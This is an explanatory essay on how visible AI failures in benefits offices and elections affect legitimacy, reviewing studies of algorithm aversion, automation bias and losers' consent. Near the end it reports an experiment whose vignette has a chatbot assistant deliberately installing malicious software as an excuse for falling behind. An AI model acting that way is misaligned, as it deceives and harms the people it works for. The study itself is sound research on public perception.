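# How visible failures of institutional AI affect legitimacy in contested decisions

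## Legitimacy, contested decisions and what counts as a visible failure

Institutional AI is AI that a public or rule-applying institution uses to make, prepare or check its decisions. The OECD chapter *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on 200 government uses of AI, concentrated in public services, civic participation, justice and law enforcement. Many decisions in these fields have a losing side. A decision is contested when that side has the motive and the means to dispute it, as with an election result, a court ruling or a refused benefit. Its legitimacy is its acceptance as rightfully made and binding, including by those who lose. A visible failure is an outage or wrong output that the public or the people affected learn about, whether or not it changed any outcome.

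Suppose a benefits office's AI decides 10,000 claims in one year. It grants 8,000 and refuses 2,000, including 40 from people who qualified for the money. Nobody at the office notices these errors. In the spring, a newspaper reporter compares some refusal letters with the claimants' payslips, finds the pattern and publishes it.

The office can truthfully answer that its system wrongly refused 40 in 10,000 claims, or 0.4%, and might add that its caseworkers used to wrongly refuse 100 in 10,000. But the people who lost will count the errors among refusals only. Of the 2,000 claimants refused, 40 were refused wrongly, or one in fifty, and none of the 2,000 can tell from the letter whether their own refusal was a mistake.

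### Accuracy, trust, reliance and legitimacy

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right. The newspaper story did not change the AI's accuracy. If the office had installed an update that doubled the errors to 80 and told no one, accuracy would have fallen without any public reaction.

Trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe it as the belief that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation, and they distinguish it from reliance, which is observable behavior. The story could halve claimants' trust overnight without changing their reliance, because they have no other benefits office to apply to. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that a person may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it.

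The gap between trust and use also appears where people have a choice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study of students choosing between human experts and AI systems, found low trust in the AI together with high reliance on it. The students liked being able to ask at any hour, anonymously and without being judged. The study was small and qualitative, and it covered homework-like questions rather than benefits, but convenience can also increase use without trust in a benefits office. If the office made paper applicants wait an hour on the telephone, more people would use the AI portal, and a manager who read the usage figures as a sign of public confidence would be wrong.

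People can also become less willing to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human, especially after seeing it err. This tendency to choose the less accurate human is called algorithm aversion. An example is a claimant who now insists on a caseworker, even though caseworkers have a higher error rate.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish legitimacy from both trust and observed reliance, and tie it to whether people regard AI as an appropriate actor for the role. If a court rules that the law requires an official to decide every refusal, the AI's error rate stays the same and claimants may rate its arithmetic as highly as before, but they now have good grounds to treat all 2,000 refusals as not binding. Conversely, a claimant may think the system crude and still accept a refusal because an independent tribunal heard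 the appeal.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that writers used "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, which makes the research harder to follow. In this literature, "acceptance" usually means willingness to use AI, so a survey that reports high acceptance of government AI may not have measured whether someone whose claim was refused would accept the decision.

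### Belief and norm, results and procedure

Legitimacy has a descriptive sense and a normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to rule. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when it meets some standard of justification, regardless of what people believe.

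The 40 wrong refusals failed the normative test on the day the office sent them, at least by any standard that requires an office to follow its own entitlement rules. They passed the descriptive test for months because nobody knew they were wrong. The other 1,960 were correct, but people doubted them from the morning the story ran.

The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate if it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. Suppose most claimants think no one should lose a benefit until a person has read the file, and the office has quietly stopped having anyone read the files. For Weber, the refusals stay legitimate until the claimants find out, whereas for Beetham they are already illegitimate. Beetham's view helps explain why exposure can do so much damage so fast, since a reporter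 only has to supply a fact and doesn't have to change anyone's standards. Surveys and experiments can measure belief, so "legitimacy" below has the descriptive sense unless it is labelled "normative".

People may accept a decision because the institution gets good results or because it follows a fair procedure. The benefits office appeals to results when it compares its 40 wrongful refusals with the caseworkers' 100. It could appeal to procedure if its letter gave reasons and claimants had a hearing and an appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hiring AI that recommends applicants from each group in matching proportions but gives them no way to correct its results. The paper also considers the reverse, an open and user-friendly process that keeps producing worse outcomes for one group. It adds that people can object to a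 system's structure, meaning who set its objectives and who had a voice in building it. In the benefits case, somebody decided how many wrongful refusals were worth tolerating to prevent a wrongful payment. Claimants could object to that choice even if the AI carried it out perfectly.

People currently have more confidence in the results of government AI than in its procedures. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 43% of respondents were confident that government AI would bring better-tailored services and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% expected fair treatment, and 34% expected transparency about how and where agencies use it. These are expectations about the future, and up to a quarter of respondents were neutral or did not know, so the gap of seven to nine points deserves only moderate weight. Still, it suggests that an office whose AI fails is in an awkward position, because a wrong output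 directly damages its claim to good results, which was stronger than its claim to good procedure.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even excellent performance cannot secure legitimacy, because people also ask who made the rules, whether they can understand the reasons for a decision, and whether they can have it reviewed. Abiri's main example is social media, where companies greatly widened access to speech and still faced a public revolt over their right to govern it. The example only partly supports the argument, since many critics of those companies also thought the results were bad. Still, Abiri is right on the narrower point that a low error rate is no answer to a claimant who asks what right a machine had to decide.

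### Why the losers matter most

Losers' consent is the willingness of those who lose a decision to accept it as fairly made. The idea comes from the study of elections. *Losers' Consent*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues that compared winners and losers in 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist countries. The page links losers' judgement of the political system with conflict and, in extreme cases, civil war.

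We concentrate on losers mostly because of their incentives. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, observes that winners gladly call their own government legitimate, while losers have strong incentives to argue the opposite because conceding means yielding power. The 8,000 claimants who got their money have little reason to examine how the AI works. If they tell a pollster that the office is doing well, the office learns little about whether refused claimants will accept its decisions.

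American surveys show how much people's judgement of an election can depend on who won it. Pollsters for the States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published in December 2026, interviewed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats did well. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

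Presidential elections have produced far bigger swings. In 2020, when Donald Trump lost and was contesting the defeat, 21% of his voters thought officials ran the election well, according to Pew Research Center's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024). In 2024, when he won, 93% of his voters thought so.

Losing does not always have this effect. In 2024, 84% of Kamala Harris's voters still said that the election went well. After the 2026 midterms, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) found that 81% of Republican candidates' voters were confident that their own vote was counted accurately. Most losing voters usually consent to the result, but that share can fall a long way, as it did in 2020.

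When a failure becomes visible, some people may already object to the decision. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, showed 5,370 German adults invented election outcomes, none of which mentioned any fault in the voting or counting. Respondents rated 55% of the outcomes below the midpoint of an acceptability scale, and for 23% they said they would be more likely than not to join a protest. Their responses depended mainly on which parties entered government, above all whether the party they most disliked did. These figures call for caution because the coalitions were random (some would never form in practice) and telling a survey that one would protest takes little effort. The researchers also did not vary the fairness of the procedure, so their result is compatible with the earlier research that Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026)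 summarise in *AI and Collective Decisions*, in which losers' acceptance depends more on whether the procedure seems fair than on the outcome alone.

Refused claimants differ from beaten candidates mainly in having fewer means to challenge the outcome. A candidate has a party, lawyers and a legal deadline that forces a decision. None of the 40 claimants knew about the other 39 until the newspaper reported on them. A lawyer or an opposition politician could then take up their grievances together.

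### Four kinds of visible failure

Failures leave different doubts behind, depending on what the public sees.

In an outage, people see the system stop. For example, the office's claims portal goes down for three days, or the results transmission system, which electronically carries polling-station results to the centre but does not cast or count votes, stops working on election night. Even when no figure is wrong, people wonder whether somebody altered the numbers during the outage and whether those who missed a deadline lost something for good. The effect on legitimacy depends heavily on whether the institution has a manual fallback, a procedure run by trained staff and with legal force that can replace the automated one when it fails.

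When an output is wrong, the public can see who was affected and compare the machine's answer with the right one. Suppose a claimant is refused because of wages she never earned. The office can correct her case in an afternoon, but the case proves that such errors happen, and people are left wondering how many others there are. Their doubt may also spread to algorithms used elsewhere. People tend to infer from one algorithm's failure that other algorithms will fail, and they do this more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people. This tendency is called algorithmic transference.

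When nobody can check an output, the visible failure is the attempt to verify it, though the output itself may be correct. A claimant asks why the office refused her and gets a score. A losing candidate asks for a recount, and the voting machine, which keeps no paper record, produces the same total from the same memory. The whole result is then in doubt, and the institution cannot clear itself even if it made no mistake. Election specialists call the missing property software independence. A voting system has it if an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots can provide this property if people check them. One way to do so is a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly sampled ballots that has a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported outcome.

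Some errors stay hidden and come out later, as in the newspaper's story. Like any wrong output, such an error makes people ask how many other outputs are wrong. It also makes them ask who in the institution knew, since when, and whether they would ever have said so. By then, people have accepted the affected decisions and acted on them. A claimant may have given up her flat before the story is published, and in the electoral version the wrong candidate may have been in office for a year. Parallel running, in which the new system operates beside the old one but only the old one's output counts, gives an institution a chance to find such errors before they harm anyone.

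One event can be several of these at once. The benefits case is a wrong output for the 40 claimants and a hidden error for newspaper readers. For the 1,960 people whom the office correctly refused, it is an output they cannot check unless the office gives them reasons.

### Ordinary software and AI

Most of the election cases in the evidence involve ordinary software rather than AI. These programs look up voters, add totals or transmit them, following fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The cases are still informative because a losing candidate can base much the same complaint on a crashed server as on a faulty model. But AI differs from ordinary software in two ways that matter to legitimacy.

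An AI's errors can be scattered over many cases. If an ordinary program misreads the date 29 February, it will misread it on every claim, and once the office finds the fault it can list the victims and pay them. But if 40 of an AI's 2,000 refusals are wrong, the people affected may have nothing identifiable in common, and the office would have to reread every refusal to find them all. (AI errors can also cluster, for instance on one ethnic group, which makes them easier to find once someone looks.) If the office rereads a random 100, it should expect to find two errors, but about one time in eight it will find none and may announce, in good faith, that the system is sound.

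The other difference is that the reasons for an AI's output can be hard to state. Abiri attributes this to the complexity of statistical models, which even experts often cannot understand, and to the secrecy of the companies that own the systems. Secrecy affects ordinary software just as much, but complexity is more particular to AI, and Abiri argues that it makes even accurate decisions look arbitrary to the people they affect. Where an institution cannot explain each decision, Abiri would have it publish the principles the system follows, send short letters in plain language when the stakes are high, and guarantee a way to contest the outcome. For the benefits office, guaranteeing a way to contest the outcome probably has to mean a fresh decision by someone who reads the file, because an appeal officer who cannot find out why the AI refused a claim has no reasoning to review.

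## How people react to an algorithm they have seen make a mistake

The benefits office can truthfully tell the newspaper that its AI wrongly refuses fewer people than its caseworkers did. The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that this answer will persuade fewer readers than it should. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet money on a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who knew nothing about its record.

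### Betting on a model or a person

In Study 1, held in a laboratory at the Wharton School, an American business school, 361 people played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They read eight facts about each real former applicant, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how successful the applicant became compared with classmates. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. Each forecast was a percentile, so 90 meant that the student would do better than 90% of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model to forecast the same outcome from the same facts.

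The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. The control group saw no forecasts before choosing how their pay would be set. The other three groups first worked through 15 applicants and learned each one's true percentile. In the human condition they made their own forecasts, in the model condition they saw the model's, and in the model-and-human condition they saw both side by side. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten, so people who chose the model could not overrule it on a case that looked odd.

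Studies 3a and 3b were run online with a different task. People guessed where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using five facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports. Those outside the control condition practised on ten states. Everyone bet on the rank of one state, earning a dollar for an exact answer and 15 cents less for each rank it was off. Study 3a had 410 participants, and Study 3b repeated it with 1,036.

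Two online teaching texts, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, recalculate the results from the original data. Both match the published figures and report how many people bet on the model in each condition.

| What people saw before betting | Bet on the model, MBA task (Study 1) | Bet on the model, airline task (Study 3b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
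| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

With the rows pooled, seeing the model perform reduced the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in the MBA task and from 57% to 43% in the airline task, a drop about a third as large. The model may have kept more supporters in the airline task because its lead over people was much bigger there. Human forecasts contained 90–97% more error than the model's in the airline studies, compared with 15–29% more in the MBA studies. Even so, most people who saw the model make about half as much error as they did bet on themselves.

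Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model did better over the practice rounds for 610 of them (83%). Yet the people who had seen both sets were among the least likely to bet on the model.

The evidence is stronger in some studies than in others. In Study 3a, people who had seen both sets of forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform, but only by a modest margin (p = 0.03). Among those who had seen the model beat them, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues report that they ran the larger Study 3b because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Study 3b confirmed the effect, including among people who had seen the model beat them. The effect is therefore probably real in both tasks, but quoting the 40-point drop from Study 1 as typical would overstate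 it, because that is the largest drop available.

Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human condition and varied how they earned their bonus. Some earned money for forecasts within five percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within 20, and some according to their average error. Aversion appeared under all three rules and was greatest when people only had to come within 20 percentiles, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts.

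In Study 4, 354 people each chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or on those of a stranger, a participant from Study 1. As before, watching the model forecast made people less likely to choose it. But they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than people in Study 1 had been to choose it over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues cautiously suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgment the algorithm would replace. If so, the caseworkers at the benefits office will object more than claimants who have seen the same errors.

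The MBA model was also a poor forecaster, missing by about 23 percentiles on average. Guessing 50 for every student would miss by about 25, assuming the students were spread evenly across the percentiles. People who watched the model reasonably thought poorly of it, but they were mistaken to prefer human forecasts that missed by about 27. Watching an AI that wrongly refuses 40 claims in 10,000 would be very different, so the size of the effect in Study 1 may not carry over to it.

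### Why the model's errors cost it more

After betting, people rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Watching the model significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, while watching the human significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human's errors were larger.

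Study 4 is the closest of the five to the position of a claimant, who compares an AI with a caseworker she doesn't know. Confidence in the stranger was 0.32 points lower among people who had seen only the stranger's forecasts than among people who had seen nothing, and the equivalent gap for the model was 0.44. People seem to forgive their own errors more readily than a stranger's, so part of the asymmetry in the other studies may come from people favoring themselves. But when people in Study 4 saw both records together, confidence in the model still fell three times as much as confidence in the stranger.

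High expectations explain some of the fall. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The actual results were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen their own results expected to get 8. Both estimates were about half as high as those of people who had seen no forecasts, so on this measure people learned proportionally about as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. The asymmetry shows up in how confident people felt and what they bet on, and much less in how many ranks they expected each to get right.

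Watching the model perform mostly lowered people's confidence in it to the level of their confidence in the human, rather than below it, yet most people then bet on the human. Those who rated the two forecasters equally tended to choose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. An institution that shows that its AI is about as good as its staff should therefore expect many people to prefer the staff.

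People may turn away from an algorithm they have seen err partly because they want perfect forecasts. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later experiments in which Dietvorst and Bharti found that the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by ten and twelve. Participants would pay more for a model with better odds of a perfect forecast, even when another model had the same average performance and expected earnings. For someone who feels errors this way, it is sensible to gamble on an erratic forecaster that is sometimes exactly right. But this cannot explain all of the 2015 result. In Study 3b, people on average thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, whatever they had seen. Even among those who individually held this view, watching the model reduced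 the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

Participants in Studies 2 to 4 also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, although they thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. Given those beliefs, dropping the model after an error makes some sense, because a caseworker who misreads a payslip may be more careful next time, while a fixed formula will repeat the error. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion, but they did not test this. A promise to improve would presumably work less well than a visible improvement.

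### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same researchers had more success when they let people change the model's forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 students.

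A second study with 816 people tested how much control people needed over a model's forecasts to be willing to use it. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% used the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% with five and 68% with two. A two-percentile change makes almost no practical difference to a forecast, and people with that limit moved forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They still made smaller errors and earned more than the people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

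These two studies told people that the model was imperfect but did not show them its errors before they chose. In a third study, 818 people worked with the model, learned how they had done and then chose a method for another round. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to use an algorithm again. An earlier draft also stated that being able to adjust the forecasts made people more tolerant of errors and kept them from losing confidence in the algorithm after it erred. The abstract of the accepted version no longer makes that claim, so the conclusion that some control increases use is safer than the conclusion that it protects trust after an error.

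The preference for control may not have much to do with algorithms. In a supplementary study, people also preferred a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them. At a benefits office, the caseworker could adjust the AI's output, but the claimant could not. Allowing small adjustments might therefore persuade caseworkers to use the system while giving a refused claimant no more say than before. If caseworkers could move the output by only two percentiles, the adjustments would also give her little protection against a serious error.

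### Appreciation before the error

In the 2015 studies, most people bet on the model before they had seen any forecasts (65% in the MBA task and 54% in the airline task), which the phrase "algorithm aversion" tends to obscure. Other researchers have found that people can give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible because people can start out well disposed to an algorithm and turn against it when they see it err. They may also trust algorithms on some tasks and not on others, and whether a task seems objective or subjective makes a difference.

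More recent work also gives little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. This counts against the idea that the label "algorithm" is enough to put people off. It doesn't contradict the 2015 studies, because participants had no record of past errors to consider.

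Experience with an algorithm can also improve people's opinion of it. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. In every field, some said they had grown more positive about AI tools as they had more contact with them, particularly where their organization supported the tools. The sample is a poor guide to the public because it is small and mostly made up of people who already work with AI. But a doctor who uses a tool every day sees its successes as well as its failures and can learn which tasks not to use it for, whereas the participants in the MBA study had 15 forecasts and an all-or-nothing choice.

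### Errors by generative AI

The models in the 2015 studies were simple statistical formulas. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Its 577 American participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The researchers then asked how much they would pay for each attempt at a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether participants got to use the tool, which gave them a reason to bid what they thought the attempt was worth.

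Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. More errors meant less use, as in the older work, but the response was mild. At the success rate people had just watched, an attempt would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, so the value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only six. (The comparison is rough, since participants had to write their own instructions for new diagrams and may have expected to do worse.) People seem to have undervalued the tool when it failed once and bid close to its value when it failed five times. These figures don't suggest a sudden loss of faith at the first mistake.

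The experiment's result is weak evidence against algorithm aversion because the participants had no human alternative. The experiment measured how much an AI's errors reduce people's use of it, but it could not show whether the same errors by a person would reduce reliance on that person as much.

The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because modern AI can fail at things people find simple while succeeding at things they find difficult, and a simple failure might make the whole tool seem unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance, though easy failures lowered people's general expectations of AI somewhat more. After five easy failures, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid nine cents less than people who do so at least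 weekly. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated. It still matters for public institutions, because a benefits office serves many people who take no interest in AI, and an error such as misreading a payslip will look to them like one that no competent clerk would make.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether an early error does more harm than a late one. In the 2015 studies, the model made errors throughout the practice rounds. Anthis and colleagues showed the diagrams either from easiest to hardest or in the opposite order, so some people saw the failures early and others late. Their analysis adjusts for the order but does not separately estimate its effect. A session of perhaps half an hour also cannot show much about how people react to a system that fails after working well for three years.

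### Following advice that is wrong

Some people have the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They may, for instance, accept a recommendation that a quick check would show to be wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both automation bias and algorithm aversion in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

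Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide, and the researchers used those rounds to measure over-reliance.

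Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was correct, the public changed their answer to match wrong advice in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot establish that, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways.

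The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 45.1% of the public's rounds and 44.4% of the cadets' as algorithm aversion, meaning that the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures probably exaggerate how much more common it was. The public's percentage is based on 1,592 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice. It therefore appears to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that participants who disagreed with the AI might have kept their answers because they were confident in them, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

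A better test of aversion in the strict sense is whether people treated the AI differently from the human analyst. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for one than for the other. The cadets switched more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and trained (8.5% of rounds) than when its testing and training were described as still under way (4.6%). The public hardly responded to this information. An office that publishes its AI's test results may therefore reassure trained staff more than claimants.

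The recent experiments suggest that people sometimes abandon AI after errors and sometimes over-rely on it, depending largely on what they can see. Participants in the aircraft test got no feedback on whether the advice had been right, and some made errors by following it. Participants in the diagram test saw every failure and paid less for the tool as the failures mounted. In an institution, the person relying on the AI is often not the one who sees its errors. A caseworker with a long queue and an AI that is nearly always right has little reason to keep checking it, and Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which constantly accurate automation produced more automation bias than automation of varying accuracy. The claimant then receives a wrong decision that the caseworker approved without checking. If she can prove it was wrong, the public learns of the AI's error and the missing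 check at the same time.

### Choosing an adviser and receiving a decision

Participants in most of these experiments chose whose forecasts to use, and their own money depended on the choice. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, treat choosing an algorithm over a human decision-maker as giving up some control for a better outcome. Citizens rarely get to make that trade. A benefits office, for example, decides whether an AI will assess a claim, and the claimant has no control to give up because a caseworker would otherwise make the decision. The experiments measure reliance or willingness to pay, so we can only infer that people who would not rely on a model's forecasts would also refuse to accept its decision as binding.

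The experiments also gave people far better information than the public gets. Those who saw both the model and the human in the MBA task could compare them on the same 15 applicants, with the true answer each time. Newspaper readers see 40 wrong refusals and none of the thousands of correct decisions. They are also unlikely to see the caseworkers' old mistakes, because nobody collected or published them. If people rejected a model that they had just watched outperform them, readers who see only its failures may well judge it more harshly. But a few errors in a newspaper may also make less impression than 15 errors in a row on a screen, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

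None of the laboratory participants had lost anything because of the model before they judged it. They knew the past MBA applicants only as rows of data, so they had no reason to want a forecast overturned when the model underrated someone. An experiment on such neutral forecasters cannot separate algorithm aversion from the motive that refused claimants and losing candidates already have to dispute a decision.

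The experiments also leave out the demand for reasons that Abiri describes. One of the public-sector interviewees in the study by Yu and colleagues said that a human mistake comes with possible justifications, such as a lack of diligence, while an algorithm's mistake is "harder to explain". A lawyer said that the defense could cross-examine a probation officer and question her expertise, but cannot cross-examine the score for the risk of reoffending that replaces her testimony. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues did not need to challenge the model, since they could avoid it by betting on someone else, at an average cost of 40 cents in Study 1. A refused claimant who distrusts the AI can appeal, complain or go to a newspaper, but none of these experiments measured how an error affects her willingness to do so.

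## How one failure affects trust in other systems and in the institution

Suppose the benefits office in the next county uses a different AI, from a different supplier, and it makes very few mistakes. Claimants there read the same newspaper story about the 40 wrong refusals and may start to doubt their own county's AI. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues cannot show whether they would, because participants judged only the model they had watched. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied this question in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 experiments, most of them about government benefits, with 3,724 people in total. They found that people generalized one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalized one person's failure to other people, an effect called algorithmic transference.

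### From Arkansas to Kentucky

In Study 1a, 205 people read an altered news report about a disabled woman in Arkansas. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then recalculated her needs and cut the care to 32 hours without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group rated a Kentucky state employee doing the same job.

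The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small gap of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people who read about a human failure were also pessimistic about the next human.

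The gap recurred with other stories and other participants.

| Participants | Failure in the story | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers (Study 1a) | Cut in disability care | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300, nationally representative (1b) | Wrong British welfare payments | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 with a technology background (1c) | False accusation of benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
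| 502 online workers (2) | Wrong unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 299, nationally representative (6a) | Wrong disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| 201 parents and expectant parents (6b) | Wrong family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 200 online workers (6c) | Mishandled consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The gap was d = 0.35 in both nationally representative samples, which is probably the best estimate for the American public. In one of them, the gap appeared even though the failure concerned British welfare and the question was about Social Security in Arkansas. Knowing about technology did not seem to reduce the gap. People with a technology background showed the usual gap, and in Study 2 it did not vary with scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Discomfort with new technology did matter in Study 4, where the gap was statistically significant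 only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale. That threshold was slightly below the average score.

All the participants read about a failure before giving their ratings, so part of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms are bad at benefits work. In some of the studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling participants that 35–40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. But that figure covered all calculations, so a participant could still think that algorithms made most of the mistakes. The wording may also have widened the gap. An algorithm employed by Kentucky might handle every claim in the state, while one person would handle only a fraction, so the algorithm would have more chances to get something wrong.

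*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared reactions to chatbots and humans, although it studied wrongdoing rather than error. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, some read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad chatbot raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and the bad human raised that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. Doubt clearly spread in both cases, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

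In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and 684 participants judged all AIs or all humans. They still thought worse of AIs in general after one AI behaved badly, but no longer thought worse of humans in general after one human did. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people generalize from one human when that person belongs to a group narrow enough to seem uniform, as personal assistants may. Claimants might see caseworkers the same way. If so, a scandal about one caseworker would also lower trust in others, and the extra harm from an AI's failure would be smaller than a comparison with humans in general suggests.

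### Why people think algorithms are alike

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how people sort the world into groups. Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much various algorithms and human workers belonged to their own group. The algorithms averaged 1.86 and the humans 5.34. If people see algorithms as much alike, they would treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others.

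Study 2 tested this by asking participants how similar the algorithms, or people, doing such work across the country were to one another. The average similarity rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, a much bigger gap than the one in expected errors. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected errors, while participants' views on whether the failure came from inside or outside the decision-maker accounted for practically none. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the next failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

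The way a report describes a failure may also affect how much people doubt other systems. In Study 7, 299 people read about a scandal over wrong unemployment benefits that involved an algorithm, a person or a brand. They then rated the chance of the same error by another algorithm (5.14), another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). Participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. A headline that names the supplier might therefore damage trust in other offices less than one that uses the word "algorithm", at least until readers learn that the supplier sells algorithms.

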